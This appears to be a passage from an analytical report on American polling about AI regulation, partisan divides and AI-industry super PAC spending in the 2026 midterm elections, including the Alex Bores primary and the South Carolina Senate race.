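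Questions about slowing down show a similar effect. According to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 66% of Americans agreed in a March 2026 Ipsos survey that AI development needs to slow down. In September, Ipsos asked 1,277 adults in a poll for Reuters whether slowing it would be a good or bad thing, and 55% said good, 13% said bad, and the rest weren't sure or didn't answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Alarm about AI grew over those six months, so the lower figure is more likely due to the different question than to a change of mind.

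CBS News and YouGov also let people distinguish slowing AI from stopping it in a survey of 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, when calls for a slowdown were prominent in the news. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the country needs it to compete and expected medical and scientific breakthroughs. They mostly wanted to slow it down, with companies and the government sharing responsibility. That puts the public closest to pacing, though most respondents also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, which would be hard if it slowed down alone.

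The AI Policy Institute's exact figures need some caution because it recruited people from online panels that anyone can join, and its results by age look odd. It found that 73% of voters over 65 were concerned about AI, compared with 41% of voters under 35. In an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, younger people were more negative. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. The questions were different, but the Institute's younger respondents may have been unusual. Its main result, that most people prefer rules to a ban, is more reliable because the CBS poll had a similar result.

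### How far apart are the parties?

Most Americans say they want AI rules even if these have drawbacks. The Hindustan Times reports that eight in ten support regulation even if it slows innovation. In December 2025, Balara (2025) reported a Fox News survey in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. When Reuters/Ipsos offered a similar choice in September 2026, 73% chose safe and responsible development over staying ahead of the rest of the world.

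Democrats are more worried than Republicans on nearly every general question about AI. The next table compares five surveys from 2026. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports the results of an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters. The figures for *The Economist* come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the AP-NORC poll, which is one of the more reliable because its 2,140 adults came from a panel recruited by random sampling.

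| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, 27 February–3 March | Negative view of AI | 56% | 33% |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | More concerned than excited | 61% | 52% |
| *Economist*/YouGov, 18–21 September | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| ABC/*Post*/Ipsos, October | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |
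| ABC/*Post*/Ipsos, October | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

The parties differ, but concern about AI is not limited to the left. A majority of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and about a quarter see a high risk of extinction.

Democrats and Republicans are closer on what the government should do. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation. The survey's widest partisan gap was 11 points, on export controls, which more Republicans supported. Only 20% of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI, although federal preemption of state AI laws is White House policy. The parties hardly differ on some narrower questions. In a University of Maryland survey, 83% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats would require labels on publicly shared deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video),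 and support has barely changed since 2024.

The parties can agree on rules while disagreeing about the danger partly because a rule may appeal to people for different reasons. A Republican may want testing to keep AI away from China, while a Democrat may want it out of distrust of the companies. In the Institute's survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support testing models for national security (65% against 56%), while Democrats were more likely to want the government to lead in setting safety standards (67% against 61%).

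### Did the White House campaign polarise voters?

In mid-September, Trump called the danger a hoax and the Pentagon attacked effective altruism. If Republican voters had followed their leaders, the gap between the parties should have widened.

The best evidence that the issue became partisan comes from survey questions about the most extreme dangers. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a survey of 1,004 registered voters from around the start of March 2026, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The share was higher among Republicans (58%) and supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (61%). By October, Republicans were less likely than average to see a high risk of extinction (24%, compared with 33% of all adults). Some of them may have come to associate this fear with the other side. But the questions were about different dangers,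 so a conservative who worries about technology companies ruling over people could fear losing control to AI without ever having seen a high risk of extinction.

General opinion about AI shows no such change. Democrats and Republicans were 23 points apart on NBC's question in March and 16 points apart on ABC's in October, but NBC let respondents say they were neutral, and a third of Republicans did. If those Republicans had been forced to choose and had split evenly, about 50% of Republicans would have been negative, close to the 47% who called AI bad for society in October. The same calculation gives 68% for Democrats, compared with 63% in October. So Republicans don't seem to have warmed to AI much after hearing that its dangers were a hoax.

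Support for slowing AI down also lasted through the campaign. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports a January poll in which 60% of registered voters said the use of AI was moving too fast. In a March survey of 6,594 people, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57% thought AI was advancing too fast, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. Different pollsters asked these questions, so a change of a few points means little. AP-NORC also found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. About eight in ten adults overall thought so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

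Forlini suggests that the attacks on effective altruism backfired, because anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since they began. The evidence for this is weak. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, which have asked the same question since March, the share who think AI is having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. A three-point change could easily be chance with a sample of that size. Even if opinion did shift, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown came in the same fortnight as the White House campaign, so nobody can tell which of them caused it. A survey that questioned the same people before and after September would be much better evidence.

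### How much do voters care?

Public Citizen, which campaigns for stricter regulation, lists a poll in which 76% of voters and 71% of Republicans preferred a local candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large. Voters with this preference can still choose a candidate for other reasons.

The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives CNN's early figures on voters' top concerns in November. The economy came first with 39%, followed by democracy (32%), immigration (14%), health care (8%), foreign policy (4%) and crime (3%). These add up to 100%, so AI apparently wasn't an option. Voters who feared losing their jobs to AI would probably have chosen the economy, and those who feared the political power of AI billionaires might have chosen democracy. The poll suggests that pollsters, at least, didn't yet treat AI as one of the main issues dividing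 the electorate, but it can't show where AI would have ranked.

In CBS's exit poll, over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote. But a voter can have several major factors, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says data centres weren't the most crucial issue. According to NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would harm society more than help it.

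Neither party has persuaded voters that it can handle AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. But in Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, from April, almost everybody picked a party, and the Democrats led by 51% to 46%. Many people choose "neither" when they can, which would be odd if they already saw AI regulation as one party's cause.

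### Who paid for the AI campaigns?

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First wants stricter rules. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25m. Greg Brockman of OpenAI also gave $25m, but backed out of giving another $25m after many OpenAI employees objected. Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he wouldn't donate again. The network had announced $140m in commitments. It spent at least $54m and had just over $20m left at the end, so donors seem not to have paid everything they promised.

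Public First says it spent more than $63m. Carson leads it with Chris Stewart, a Republican former congressman. Its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1m, and others whom NDTV Profit describes as AI safety advocates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions more to a non-profit linked to the network, on the condition that the money doesn't go to elections. The condition keeps Anthropic's own money out of campaign advertisements, but the gift could still free other donors' money to pay for them.

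This confirms part of what critics say about AI safety advocates. By late 2026 they had a well-funded political operation that had close ties to one AI company and reported spending more than its main opponent. But the operation isn't an arm of the Democratic Party. It supported Maloy in Utah, spent $263,000 on Republican Senator Pete Ricketts in his Nebraska primary, and spent $960,000 on another Republican in an Alabama primary. In North Carolina it helped Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a Democratic commission on AI, defeat a challenger from her left.

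The totals are rough. Together the two networks report at least $117m. Stan cites a lower figure, $79m from all AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker by Molly White, a writer who follows the technology industry's political spending. Part of the difference is probably money that didn't go to congressional races. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2m on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. The AI networks also spent much less than some other technology donors. Elon Musk spent more than $445m on the election, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166m.

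### Why the win rates mean little

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them won. Two more, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith in Mississippi, were still waiting for results when NDTV Profit published its count, so the total could reach 43. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won.

Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, so its success rate of at least 85%, compared with Public First's 59%, doesn't show that voters liked its policies. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Giving money to candidates who would have won anyway raises a group's success rate. It may also make sense for the group, since winners remember their donors.

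Candidates who win with Leading the Future's backing may still not vote the way its funders want. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulations that those funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids".

### The race against Alex Bores

The most expensive AI contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1m against him, and Public First spent about $15m supporting him, nearly a quarter of its spending for the whole campaign. Bores finished second.

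Leading the Future could reasonably claim to have made an example of the law's author. Other legislators may now hesitate before sponsoring a similar bill, which is what such groups usually want. But the district chose Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Public First outspent its opponents by almost two to one and still lost, which suggests that spending by either side had a limited effect.

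The victory also mobilised AI safety advocates, and Brockman's employees objected to his donations after the race. A pro-regulation super PAC called Guardrails Alliance launched the same month to oppose groups like Leading the Future. It later spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had helped in her primary, and she lost.

### South Carolina and the Democratic wave

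The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other close race in the general election. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8m (just over $4.1m, according to NDTV Profit) supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Graham lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

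Carson said the result shows that "being pro-data center can't help you". He may be right, but Democrats also won Senate races in Texas, Iowa, Kansas, Maine and Ohio that night, and CNN's exit poll put Trump's approval at 38%. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counts nine defeats for candidates backed by cryptocurrency or AI super PACs in the first 12 competitive races decided. Most of the money on the losing side came from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent over $64m in Ohio alone, so the defeats are weak evidence of voters' views on AI.

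Testing whether voters rewarded support for AI regulation would require comparing candidates of the same party in similar districts. The nearest available comparison is discouraging for safety advocates. Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If AI regulation had been decisive, Public First's Republicans should have survived the wave more often than Leading the Future's. The Alabama Republican backed by Public First lost even though the state had redrawn the district to favour his party.

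Public First helped elect two legislators who know the subject well: Scott Wiener, who sponsored California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Rutinel unseated a Republican and made his record on AI central to his campaign. He is better evidence than Andrews that a candidate can win on AI regulation, though he too benefited from the electoral wave.

Anger about data centres was much more visible than fear of superintelligence. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, even though they mostly voted for Republican candidates. The anger had been building all year. Between February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres near them and 30% were neutral.

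People can oppose a data centre because of its noise, its water use or their electricity bills without having any opinion about superintelligence. Many AI safety advocates don't share this opposition to data centres. Anthropic, which supports Public First's side with money and whose founder also supports it, needs enormous data centres for its own models.

Still, the two subjects overlap somewhat. In the CBS exit poll, voters who think AI does more harm than good were also the ones who opposed data centres. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety rules. So some of the opposition probably comes from distrust of the technology, which stricter rules might reduce.

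### What the new majority has announced

The Democrats who will control Congress in January have promised to confront the AI industry, but they haven't promised to halt it. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Greg Casar said the House majority must make it "a top priority" to protect jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Foushee wants to regulate chatbots and set federal standards for transparency and accountability.

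Those priorities cover much more than the safety of frontier models, and a Democrat could pursue most of them without thinking AI might kill everyone. Some Democrats do talk about extinction. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning their own AI could end humanity. He was criticising their hypocrisy at least as much as endorsing their warning.

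Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The Democrats will therefore need Republicans such as Hawley, and the two parties are more likely to agree on his testing bill than on the ban Casar wants. Markey's subpoenas are easier to issue, because a committee majority can do so without Republican votes or Trump's signature.
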